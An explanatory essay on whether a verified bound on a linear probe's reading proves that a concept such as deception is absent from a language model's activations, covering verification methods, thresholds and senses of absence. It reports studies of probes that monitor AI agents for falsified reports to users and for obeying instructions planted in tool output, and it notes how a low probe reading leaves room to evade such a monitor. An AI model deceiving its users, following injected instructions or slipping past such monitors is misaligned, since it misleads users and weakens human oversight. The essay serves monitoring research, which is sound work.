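# Whether bounding a linear probe's output certifies that a concept is absent

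## What are a linear probe, a concept and a verified bound?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations and returns a score for some concept, such as deception. Researchers use probes to monitor language models because a model's text may not reveal the computation that produced it. Neural network verification, a branch of formal methods, proves mathematically how a network behaves on every input in a specified set. Because a probe's score is computed from the network's activations, a verifier can sometimes prove that the score stays below a limit for every input in the set. Whether this proof also certifies that the concept is absent from the activations on those inputs depends on several premises about probes and concepts that the proof does not establish.

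### Activations and concepts

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list. For a given input, the list a layer produces is its activation, written as a vector h. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each token at each layer. In GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, each activation has 768 numbers.

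Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the total after a given layer as the total before it plus two terms. The first comes from an attention module, which moves information between tokens. The second comes from a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, so the residual stream is a natural place to attach a probe.

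Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Dogs and the colour red qualify, and units for which people have no word may too. Deception also qualifies, but it is a harder case than red because it depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker had already observed. A probe is trained on examples that somebody has labelled, not on the concept itself.

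### From labelled examples to a threshold

To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The probe's score for an activation h, called the reading, is w·h + b, where w holds one weight for each number in h and b is a constant. The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average activation for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it. Logistic regression instead turns the reading into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

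The difference of means is crude, but it can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a hidden harmful policy that only a certain trigger activates. The probe's examples were questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. None of these examples contained the trigger, yet the probe separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one.

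Acting on a probe's reading also requires a threshold above which the concept counts as detected. Researchers usually set it so that only a small share of examples without the concept, often 1%, score above it. That share is the false-positive rate. The detection rate is the share of examples with the concept that score above the threshold, and an example with the concept that scores below it is a miss.

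The choice of threshold can matter a great deal, even for a probe that ranks examples well. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents doing everyday errands in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, and had a language model judge whether each agent's report to its user matched the record of its actions. They then replayed the transcripts through a different model, the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted logistic-regression probes to its activations at layer 27. One probe targets falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts. It reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents. Its performance as an alarm was as follows.

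| False-positive rate, per neutral turn | Falsifying transcripts caught, of 37 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 30 |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 16 |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 0 |

The threshold in the bottom row catches everything, but it clearly produces many false alarms. Its 5% false-alarm rate is per turn, and the transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, about 56% of honest transcripts of that length would trigger at least one (1 − 0.95^16). Real turns are probably correlated, so the true figure may be lower.

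Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a starker example of a probe that ranks cases well but fails as an alarm. The probe was meant to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of 38 genuine cases. Gao also calculates how many negative examples are needed to certify a threshold statistically. If the threshold is set at the highest reading among m independent negatives, the probability that more than 5% of new negatives would exceed it is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the same formula requires 299 negatives. This certificate limits only false alarms and gives no information about misses, which a claim of absence depends on.

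### Why a direction should stand for a concept

A weighted sum is a very restricted kind of classifier. The main reason to expect it to capture something like deception is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. On this view, an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. Adding more of a direction to an activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting the activation onto the direction should measure how strongly the concept is present.

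Geometrically, a probe's weights w are also a direction: the one at right angles to the boundary between "present" and "absent". Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, follow the common practice of taking this vector, when the probe is accurate, to point along the concept. If the hypothesis holds for the concept, and if w really matches its direction, then a high reading means a lot of the concept and a low reading means little of it. (Even then, any other feature whose direction is not at right angles to w also adds to the reading or subtracts from it.)

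Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that linear features are the best representation for all concepts, from a weak version, that they are the best representation for some. The success of linear probes on many models supports the weak version, and so do experiments that change a model's behaviour, such as its tendency to refuse requests, by adding a single vector. Documented cases of features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces count against the strong version. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. An approximation is good enough for someone building a detector, who can measure how often the detector works. Proving that a concept is absent is much more demanding, because the hypothesis must hold for that particular concept and model.

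### Proving a property over a whole region

Testing a network means running it on some inputs and checking the results. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Verification tries to prove that a given kind of bug is absent. A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a property of the output. The region is often a small box around one reference input, containing every input whose coordinates each differ from the reference by at most some ε. The solver must either prove that the property holds for every input in the region or find a counterexample, which is an input there for which the property fails.

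Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. Two hidden units compute u = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and v = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is y = −u − v. The property to prove is that y always exceeds −5. This is true because u and v are never both positive, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, which is at least −4. Interval arithmetic, the proof method that takes the least compute, fails to prove it. This method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, u and v each lie between 0 and 4, which puts y between −8 and 0. These ranges are correct, but the last is too wide to show that y exceeds −5. Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof. Where x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, v is zero and y is at least −4, and the other case is symmetric. Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this process by computing bounds and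 splitting wherever the bounds are too loose.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses definitions under which a verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, so on the toy network it answers "don't know" rather than giving a wrong answer. Certification requires soundness because an unsound verifier may certify a network that lacks the property. Incompleteness is less serious, since it only means that the verifier may fail to certify a network that has the property. The annual competition for these tools therefore penalizes wrong answers heavily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, zero for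 running out of time, and a penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer.

Verifiers generally analyse an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every operation. Szász and colleagues proved that soundness for the idealised network does not guarantee soundness for the deployed one.

### The probe as an extra neuron

This machinery needs little change to handle a probe. The researcher cuts the network off at the layer the probe reads and attaches the probe there. Konz and colleagues treat the result as a single model, which they label "subnetwork + probe". The probe is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it amounts to one more output neuron. If the researcher rescaled the activations before fitting, as Zhang and colleagues did, the rescaling can be folded into w and b. The researcher can also drop the S-shaped function of logistic regression, because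 it never changes which of two readings is higher.

The property to prove is that w·h(x) + b < t for every input x in the region, where t is the threshold. Bunel and colleagues show how to put any linear inequality like this into a standard form by adding a final layer. Here that layer is a neuron with weights −w and constant t − b, so its output is the threshold minus the probe's reading. If the smallest value of this output over the region is positive, the bound holds. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. When the alarm depends on the highest reading over many tokens, the property becomes a conjunction of inequalities, one per token, which their construction handles by adding a unit that takes a maximum.

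Earlier work has verified similar properties. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes proofs for two image models that, within chosen regions of the space of internal representations, a given prediction implies that one concept scores higher than another. The problems reduced to linear constraints, and each took less than a few seconds to solve. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) adapted existing verifiers to language models, including GPT-2, to bound the mismatch between a model's own computation and the small networks that researchers train to make it readable. Because words are discrete, they built the input region by taking, for each token, the embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the model's input) of the word and its synonyms, together with all the points in between.

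Scale is the main obstacle. The verifiers could not yet propagate that region through a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer from the activations that individual perturbed inputs produced there. A bound over such a region is proven for the activations inside it, but there is no proof that every input in the original region produces activations that fall inside.

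### From a bound to a conclusion

Suppose that the technical difficulties are solved and a sound verifier returns a proof. The argument from there to the conclusion that people care about has three steps:

1. For every input in the region, the probe's reading is below the threshold.
2. Where the reading is below the threshold, the concept is absent from the activations.
3. Where the concept is absent from the activations, it does not shape the model's behaviour.

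The verifier proves only the first step. The other two are claims about what the probe's output measures and how the model works, and they need different evidence.

The falsification probe shows that the second step can hide many misses. At its 1% threshold, 30 of the 37 transcripts that the judge had marked as containing a false claim stayed below the threshold at every token. If those 30 transcripts are the input region, the verified bound holds trivially and the proof contains no error, yet every input is a miss. The false claims may have been in the transcripts but not in the activations of the model that processed them, so "absent" can mean absent from the text or absent from the activations.

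The second step follows an older habit of taking a probe's low accuracy as a sign that the network does not represent the property at all. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) documents this habit in early studies, and Barez and colleagues list it among the inappropriate uses of probing. The inference from a verified bound is weaker still. Researchers in the older studies had searched for a classifier that could recover the property and failed, whereas a bound on the probe's output covers only one classifier, fixed beforehand, which may have been quite accurate on its own test data.

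The third step can fail even if the second holds, since a probe reads one layer and the network goes on computing after it. Konz and colleagues trained probes for the concept "snake" at several depths of an image classifier. The concept did not appear to be present in the very early layers, and probe accuracy rose with depth. The classifier had been trained to recognise 17 kinds of snake, so proving the concept absent from one of its first layers would not show that snakes made no difference to its output.

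## What does a proof that the reading stays below a threshold establish?

Let X be the input region, h(x) the activation for an input x at the probe's layer, and τ the threshold. The verified bound is then the statement:

for all x in X, w·h(x) + b ≤ τ.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the same form for any property of a network's output. A verifier that shows X contains no counterexample has proved that the property holds for every input in X.

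### The scope of the statement

The proof holds only for the particular h and X in the formula. The function h depends on the model's weights, so even a little further training produces a different function that the old proof does not cover. (Ladner and colleagues list one verifier, NNV, that can also let the weights vary, which might cover small changes.) The function is also specific to one layer and, in a language model, to one token, so the proof does not bound the vector the model computes at the next token. X may also be narrow. For example, if it contains only a prompt and versions of that prompt with synonyms swapped in, it excludes the same prompt with its clauses reordered.

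The bound is also specific to w and b. Refitting the probe on a fresh sample of similar examples will give slightly different weights w′. For an activation h of length R, w′·h and w·h can differ by as much as ‖w′ − w‖R, where ‖w′ − w‖ is the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. So a proof for the first probe is only sure to hold for the second if it leaves a margin of that size, plus any difference between the constants.

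The bound can hold over a region full of inputs that contain the concept, as the 30 missed transcripts illustrate. The proof establishes a fact about the probe. For example, if people already know that the concept is absent throughout X, the proof shows that the probe raises no false alarms there.

The bound shows that the concept is absent from X only if the probe never misses the concept there. Given the proven bound, that condition holds exactly when the concept is absent from X, which is the question at issue. Nobody can confirm it by testing the probe on examples of the concept from X, because if the condition holds, X contains no such examples. Support has to come from the probe's record outside X or from knowledge of how the model encodes the concept.

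### How verifiers prove the bound, and for which networks

Interval arithmetic computes the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + c and its inputs lie between the limits in vectors l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The smallest possible values of y are then W⁺l + W⁻u + c, and the largest are W⁺u + W⁻l + c. Many networks next apply the function relu(z) = max(z, 0), which never decreases, so the verifier can apply it to both limits. The same formula gives an upper limit on the probe's reading, and if that limit is at most τ, the proof is complete.

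The formula treats related quantities as independent, so its limits were too loose for the earlier toy network. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, and another computes x₁ − x₂. Interval arithmetic puts the sum of the two outputs between −4 and 4, although that sum equals 2x₁. The CROWN method finds the exact range, −2 to 2, by keeping each limit as a linear function of the original inputs. When a relu's input might be positive or negative, CROWN bounds the relu between two straight lines.

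If the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound splits the problem by fixing one ReLU at a time as on or off. This search is exact and settles every case given enough time, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the search can take exponential time in the worst case. Nearly all of that time is spent on the underlying model rather than the probe.

The annual verification competition shows fairly well which networks this works for. Ladner and colleagues describe the following benchmarks, among others, for 2026.

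| Network | Parameters | Input region |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A box around the embeddings of one sentence's rewordings |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, with each pixel free to move by 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with between one pixel and all 150,528 free to change |

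The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. On the CIFAR-100 networks it solved 160 of 200, with a limit of 100 seconds for each. The network in the last row of the table is large, but a large network is much easier to verify when only a few pixels can change. The transformers are more relevant to probes on language models, but they have only two or three layers because the team that proposed the benchmark deliberately shrank them. The sentence classifier is closer to language, but a language model first turns the sentences into vectors, and the proof covers only the small network that reads those vectors. The largest networks in the benchmarks have not grown much either, since VGGNet16 was already included a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

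A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Of the 13 tools that competed in 2026, eight returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool had 955 such results, largely because of a late bug, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Some tools do not always aim for proof. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs and reports that a property holds when the samples suggest it does, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs of the properties they report as true, so that a separate program can check those proofs.

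### A correct proof over a region where the concept is present

A probe's reading can stay below a threshold while the concept is present, even in a network with only two hidden neurons. Suppose the neurons compute h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁), so that the output h₁ + h₂ is the distance between the two inputs, and the concept is "the inputs differ by more than 0.5".

Suppose a researcher happens to collect only examples in which x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so h₂ is zero in all of them. A value that is always zero has no influence on the fit, so the difference-of-means method gives h₂ a weight of zero, as does logistic regression if it starts from zero weights. The resulting probe reads only h₁, and with a threshold of 0.5 it correctly classifies every example of this kind, including any the researcher held back for testing.

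Let X contain every input with x₁ between 0 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic is enough to bound the reading. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and the reading is at most 0.4 everywhere in X. The proof is correct and leaves some margin below the threshold. But the concept is present at the input (0, 1), where x₁ and x₂ differ by 1, twice as much as the concept requires. There h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1, and the reading is 0. The concept also affects the output at this input, since setting h₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

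The probe also misses the concept at every other input where x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 0.5, a region that covers 30% of X by area. Only a fifth of X, the part where x₁ is at least x₂, resembles the examples the researcher used to fit and test the probe.

The failure occurs even though the linear representation hypothesis holds for this concept. In this network, a linear probe that reads h₁ + h₂ detects the concept perfectly, and a verifier that tried to bound that probe's output over X would return (0, 1) as a counterexample. But the researcher's examples gave no reason to prefer this probe to the one that reads h₁ alone.

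### How much of the concept one bound leaves room for

The example generalises because bounding a linear probe's output can only rule out activations on one side of a flat boundary. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose attaching linear concept classifiers to the hidden layers of an image network with fixed weights, and note that the activations such a classifier counts as positive form a half-space. A verified bound guarantees that the activation stays in the opposite half-space. How much of the concept can remain there depends on the angle between the probe's weight vector and the direction that actually carries the concept.

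Suppose the probe's weight vector w has length 1 and its constant b is zero. Any other probe can be put in this form by subtracting b from the threshold τ, then dividing the result and w by the length of w. Let c be a vector of length 1 along the true concept direction, at an angle θ of at most 90° to w, so that the strength of the concept in an activation h is c·h. Suppose also that no activation is longer than R and that τ lies between 0 and R.

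Only the plane that contains w and c matters. An activation of length R in this plane, at an angle φ from w, has a reading of R cos φ and a concept strength of R cos(φ − θ). Without the bound, the strength would be greatest at φ = θ, where it equals R and the reading is R cos θ. If R cos θ exceeds τ, the bound excludes this activation. The nearest permitted angle is the φ* for which cos φ* = τ/R, and the greatest possible strength is:

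R cos(φ* − θ) = τ cos θ + sin θ · √(R² − τ²).

If R cos θ ≤ τ, the bound allows even the strongest possible activation, so the strength can reach R. For R = 10 and τ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Angle between w and the concept | Cosine | Greatest concept strength still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 9.1 |
| 85° | 0.09 | 10.0 |

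If the probe is perfectly aligned with the concept, a proof that the reading stays below a threshold also keeps the concept's strength below that threshold. At 30°, a cosine similarity of 0.87 that many people would consider a close match, the concept can still reach more than half of its maximum strength. Even with a stricter threshold of τ = 0, the strength at 30° can reach 5. To rule out every positive strength at that angle, the verifier would have to prove that the reading never rises above −5. Without the limit R, the strength is unbounded at any angle above zero.

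The formula assumes that the model can produce any activation up to length R, which is pessimistic. In the two-neuron network, the concept direction lies at 45° to w. With R = 1 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives a maximum strength of 0.97, but the true maximum over X is 0.71 because h₁ and h₂ are never positive together. Both values exceed 0.35, the level above which the concept counts as present on this scale, so the bound does not rule out the concept in either case. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether real networks encode concepts outside the probe's direction.

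Some safety methods already define safety using half-spaces. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) fitted a set of half-spaces to features computed from language models' activations, and treated any state inside all of them as "therefore safe". The fitted boundaries agreed with the labels on 91% of test cases for Llama2-7B and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) did better on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95% to 99% per category of harm, mostly using two half-spaces for each. They tested only on data of the same kind as the training data, and they say it is an oversimplification to think that each concept has a single direction.

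Chen and colleagues' method also moves activations back inside the boundaries while the model generates text. The same approach can guarantee a bound on a probe's reading for every possible input, by subtracting the excess along w whenever w·h exceeds τ. The proof then takes one line and requires no verifier. Capping h₁ at 0.5 in the two-neuron network does this, and the network still outputs 1 at (0, 1). Because anyone can make such a bound true this easily, it seems unlikely that the bound alone could certify that a concept is absent.

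### A property detector on a driving network

The concept in the two-neuron network has a formula that anyone can check, but most concepts don't, so verification has to rely on a learned detector. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied an Audi network that computes a vehicle's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, so they trained a second network to detect the bend from the values of neurons close to the driving network's output. A verifier then searched for neuron values at which the detector reports a bend and the driving network's output is dangerous.

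If there are no such values, the driving network is safe on every image of a right-hand bend that the detector recognises. To extend this to all right-hand bends, Cheng and colleagues assume what they call perfect generalization, which means that a detector that makes no mistakes on its training data makes none on any other input. This is an especially strong form of the premise of no misses, and they do not claim to have shown that it is true.

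The paper also accounts for the detector's errors. Let γ be the probability that an input has the property and the detector does not report it. The proof leaves these inputs out, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the driving network behaves safely on every training image whose bend the detector missed. False reports don't weaken the guarantee, since they only add cases for the verifier to check.

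The weakened guarantee is easy to overrate. Suppose that 2% of images show a right-hand bend and that the detector misses half of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, even though the proof does not cover half of the images with a right-hand bend. γ is also a probability over some distribution of images, so the guarantee no longer applies to all images, only to images like those used to estimate γ.

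The detector here selects the inputs to be checked, so the proof doesn't cover any input it misses. In a certificate of absence, the detector is a probe, and the verifier bounds its output over a region of inputs. An input the probe misses stays inside that region, so the certificate wrongly covers it. In both cases the proof can be correct, with the error entirely in the detector.

Cheng and colleagues recorded neuron values on training images from one stretch of a German motorway and used the range of each neuron as the region. If they had started from all possible images, the verifier would have returned counterexamples that no camera would ever record. Sometimes they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons, because the simple ranges were often too loose. The proof therefore depends on a monitor that warns whenever a new image takes a neuron outside its recorded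 range. Under this condition, they proved that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and suspected that the main reason was the driving network itself.

The same shortcut would make it easy to bound a probe's reading in a language model of any size. One would record activations at the probe's layer, find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, and add up the worst case for each weight. But a monitor would have to check that every new activation falls within these ranges, and it could compute the reading from that activation instead, so the bound adds very little to running the probe.

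For some properties, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the detector barely did better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network tends to eliminate information unrelated to its output before the last layers, and that these properties may be unrelated to where the car should go next. If they are right, the detector failed because there was little left to detect. But it would also fail if the information were present in a form it had not learned to detect. Bounding the output of a detector that performs near chance would not show which explanation is correct.

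### Concept directions taken from another model

Cheng and colleagues needed labelled images for every property. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* instead takes its concept directions from CLIP, a separate model that represents images and captions as vectors in a common space. The direction for "metallic" is the average of CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The network to be verified, an image classifier called ResNet18, has its own activation space, so a fitted map, Mh + d, converts its activation h for an image into an approximation of CLIP's vector for the same image. A concept's strength is the cosine between the converted vector and the concept's direction.

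The claims to be proved were orderings, for example that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger than "coloured eyes". The two strengths are cosines with the length of the converted vector in their denominators, so that length cancels when they are compared. The ordering then depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the classifier's activations plus a constant. Each ordering is in effect a linear probe whose weights come from captions and the fitted map, and the proof bounds the probe's reading.

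What such a proof establishes depends on how accurately the map reproduces CLIP's vectors. On test images its R² was 0.786, so it failed to reproduce about a fifth of the variation. The researchers call a map faithful if it gives exactly CLIP's vector for every input, and they found counterexamples showing that this map is not faithful. One was a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 classified as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but its classification rule returned "ship" when applied to the converted ResNet18 activation.

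ResNet18 really had taken the plane for a ship, and the purpose was to study ResNet18, so the map arguably ought to behave this way. But the converted vector is then not CLIP's vector for the image, and it is less clear that directions derived from CLIP's captions keep their meaning when applied to it. The researchers checked this by measuring how often the orderings that people would expect for each class held on test images, and the results were mostly good. That supports using the map on typical images, but a proof concerns every point in a region.

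The proofs succeeded only in small regions. The researchers built boxes from the ranges of recorded activations, as Cheng and colleagues had done, and tried to prove only orderings that held on more than 95% of training images. Over a box that covered every image classified as a truck, the verifier found violations, and one of the larger ones was for the ordering of wheels over coloured eyes. The researchers attributed many violations to noise in the boxes. Smaller boxes, each built from images on which similar neurons were active, reduced the violations. However, the few truck and car boxes in which every ordering held each contained only one activation, so those proofs established no more than a test of that activation would.

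Dankworth and Schwalbe raise two further objections. CLIP may not distinguish terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon", and a method tied to one layer can miss simple visual concepts that appear early in a network and fade later. Their own proposal also makes it hard to tell whether the network or the concept classifier is wrong. A counterexample to "red and octagonal implies stop sign" can occur because the network mislabels a stop sign, or because a concept classifier labels a grey sign red. Proofs are ambiguous in the same way. "Wheels" may be stronger than "coloured eyes" throughout a box because the classifier represents trucks sensibly, or merely because of where the two caption directions happen to point.

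### What the proof does that testing cannot

Even a conditional proof excludes every reading above the threshold in the region it covers, which no test set can do. If each of 20 words in a prompt has five acceptable variants, there are about 95 trillion possible prompts. If a researcher tests 10,000 of them at random and finds no reading above the threshold, then at 95% confidence up to 0.03% of the prompts, or nearly 29 billion, could still produce one, whereas a proof would establish that none do.

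A better search for high readings also cannot always replace the proof. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that standard attack methods have difficulty finding. Tests that use those methods could pass a network that violates the property being checked, but a sound verifier would not certify it.

A proven bound is useful even before anyone knows what the probe measures or what it misses. If researchers later learn that a probe captures everything the model encodes about deception on a certain kind of prompt, an existing bound for those prompts certifies absence without any new computation. A failed proof is useful immediately when an exact search refutes the bound, because the search returns a specific input with a high reading, which a person can read and judge.

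The advantage matters less against someone who is trying to evade the probe. That person wants a prompt on which the model deceives while the reading stays low, and an upper bound on the reading does not make such a prompt harder to find.

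## What could it mean for a concept to be absent?

A concept can be absent from an input, from the statistics of a model's activations, or from what the model does with them. A certificate of absence could therefore mean at least five different things, each with its own test.

| Sense | The concept is absent if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Input absence | the input does not contain it | Label the input |
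| Informational absence | the activations are statistically independent of it | Check that no classifier of any kind could predict it better than a constant guess |
| Linear absence | no linear classifier can predict it from the activations better than a constant guess | Fit the best linear classifier and compare |
| Causal absence | the model makes no causal use of it | Change the encoding, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes |
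| Representational absence | no internal state of the model stands for it | Look for a state that carries information about it, that the model uses, and that could be in error |

A concept may be absent from an input but not from the model's activations. When ResNet18 classified a photograph of a plane as a ship, the photograph contained no ship, but something in the model's activations led to the answer "ship".

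Informational and linear absence describe a population of inputs, so neither applies to a single input. Let C be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty about C is its entropy, H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), which is 1 bit when both values are equally likely and 0 when C is certain. The mutual information I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h) is how much knowing the activation h reduces that uncertainty, and informational absence means that I(C; h) is zero.

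Informational and linear absence hold trivially whenever C never varies. The 30 missed transcripts from the first section all contain the concept, so H(C) is 0 over a region made up of them, and both kinds of absence hold there. These two senses are informative only over a population that mixes inputs with and without the concept, and in such a population input absence is false.

### Representation in the philosophers' sense

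Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" for an internal stand-in that a system relies on. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and an activation must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property.

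Carrying information about a concept would be too weak a criterion for representing it, since almost everything carries information about something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Nothing a driver does with the map depends on the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman also requires that the system be able to exploit the information, that doing so enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the internal state help cause that behaviour.

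Yetman rejects the criterion that a representation must be capable of being wrong. The criterion is meant to let correct representation explain success and misrepresentation explain failure, but a map that gets only the highways right serves a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would. The 2024 paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points to a different problem, noting that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing something required carrying information in this sense, no representation could be wrong. Yetman uses mutual information, which is only a degree of correlation and so leaves room for error.

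If a model misclassifies an honest statement as false, a high probe reading may correctly reflect the model's state, but anyone scoring the probe against the label will count the reading as a false alarm.

The failure of a condition shows that a concept is not represented only if that condition is necessary for representation. If all three of Harding's conditions are necessary, refuting any one of them is enough, so a proof of either informational or causal absence would also establish representational absence. Yetman presents the four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so on that account the failure of one would not establish representational absence.

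### Why activations rarely lose the information

By the data-processing inequality, I(C; f(x)) ≤ I(C; x) for any function f, so computing on data x cannot add information about a concept C. Each layer of a network computes its activations from the previous layer's, so an early layer carries at least as much information about a concept as any later one. In the snake experiment of Konz and colleagues, the information must therefore have been in the first layers too, although probes did not find it there. The later layers put it into a form that a linear probe could read.

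Processing need not remove information either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this point to BERT, a language model from Google. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, so that some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence s from them. Applying the inequality twice then gives:

I(C; s) ≥ I(C; BERT(s)) ≥ I(C; BERT⁻¹(BERT(s))) = I(C; s).

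The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal, and the activations carry exactly as much information about the concept as the sentence does.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a strong version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, in which each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. For any two different prompts, the final activations at the last token differ with probability one. The theorem has these conditions:

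- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, and every block has at least one attention head.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but relu does not because it has a corner at zero.
- Training starts from random weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

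The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, where a random draw has no chance of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that the result still holds after gradient descent, which cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume.

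The theorem concerns exact real numbers, so the paper also reports tests on actual models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two gave the same last-token activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. Appending every token in the vocabulary to each of ten prompts with very similar activations gave more than 343 billion further pairs per model, again with no match. Compressing the weights of several models to 4 bits produced no matches either.

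An algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2, taking about 28 seconds per prompt. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. Recovering a prompt efficiently from its last activation alone remains an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery from the activations as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

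Rounding limits how many prompts an activation can distinguish. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2^65,536 different vectors. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, well within the model's context limit, there are more possible prompts than vectors, and some prompts must share a last-token activation. But the activation loses information about a concept only to the extent that prompts with the concept share activations with prompts without it.

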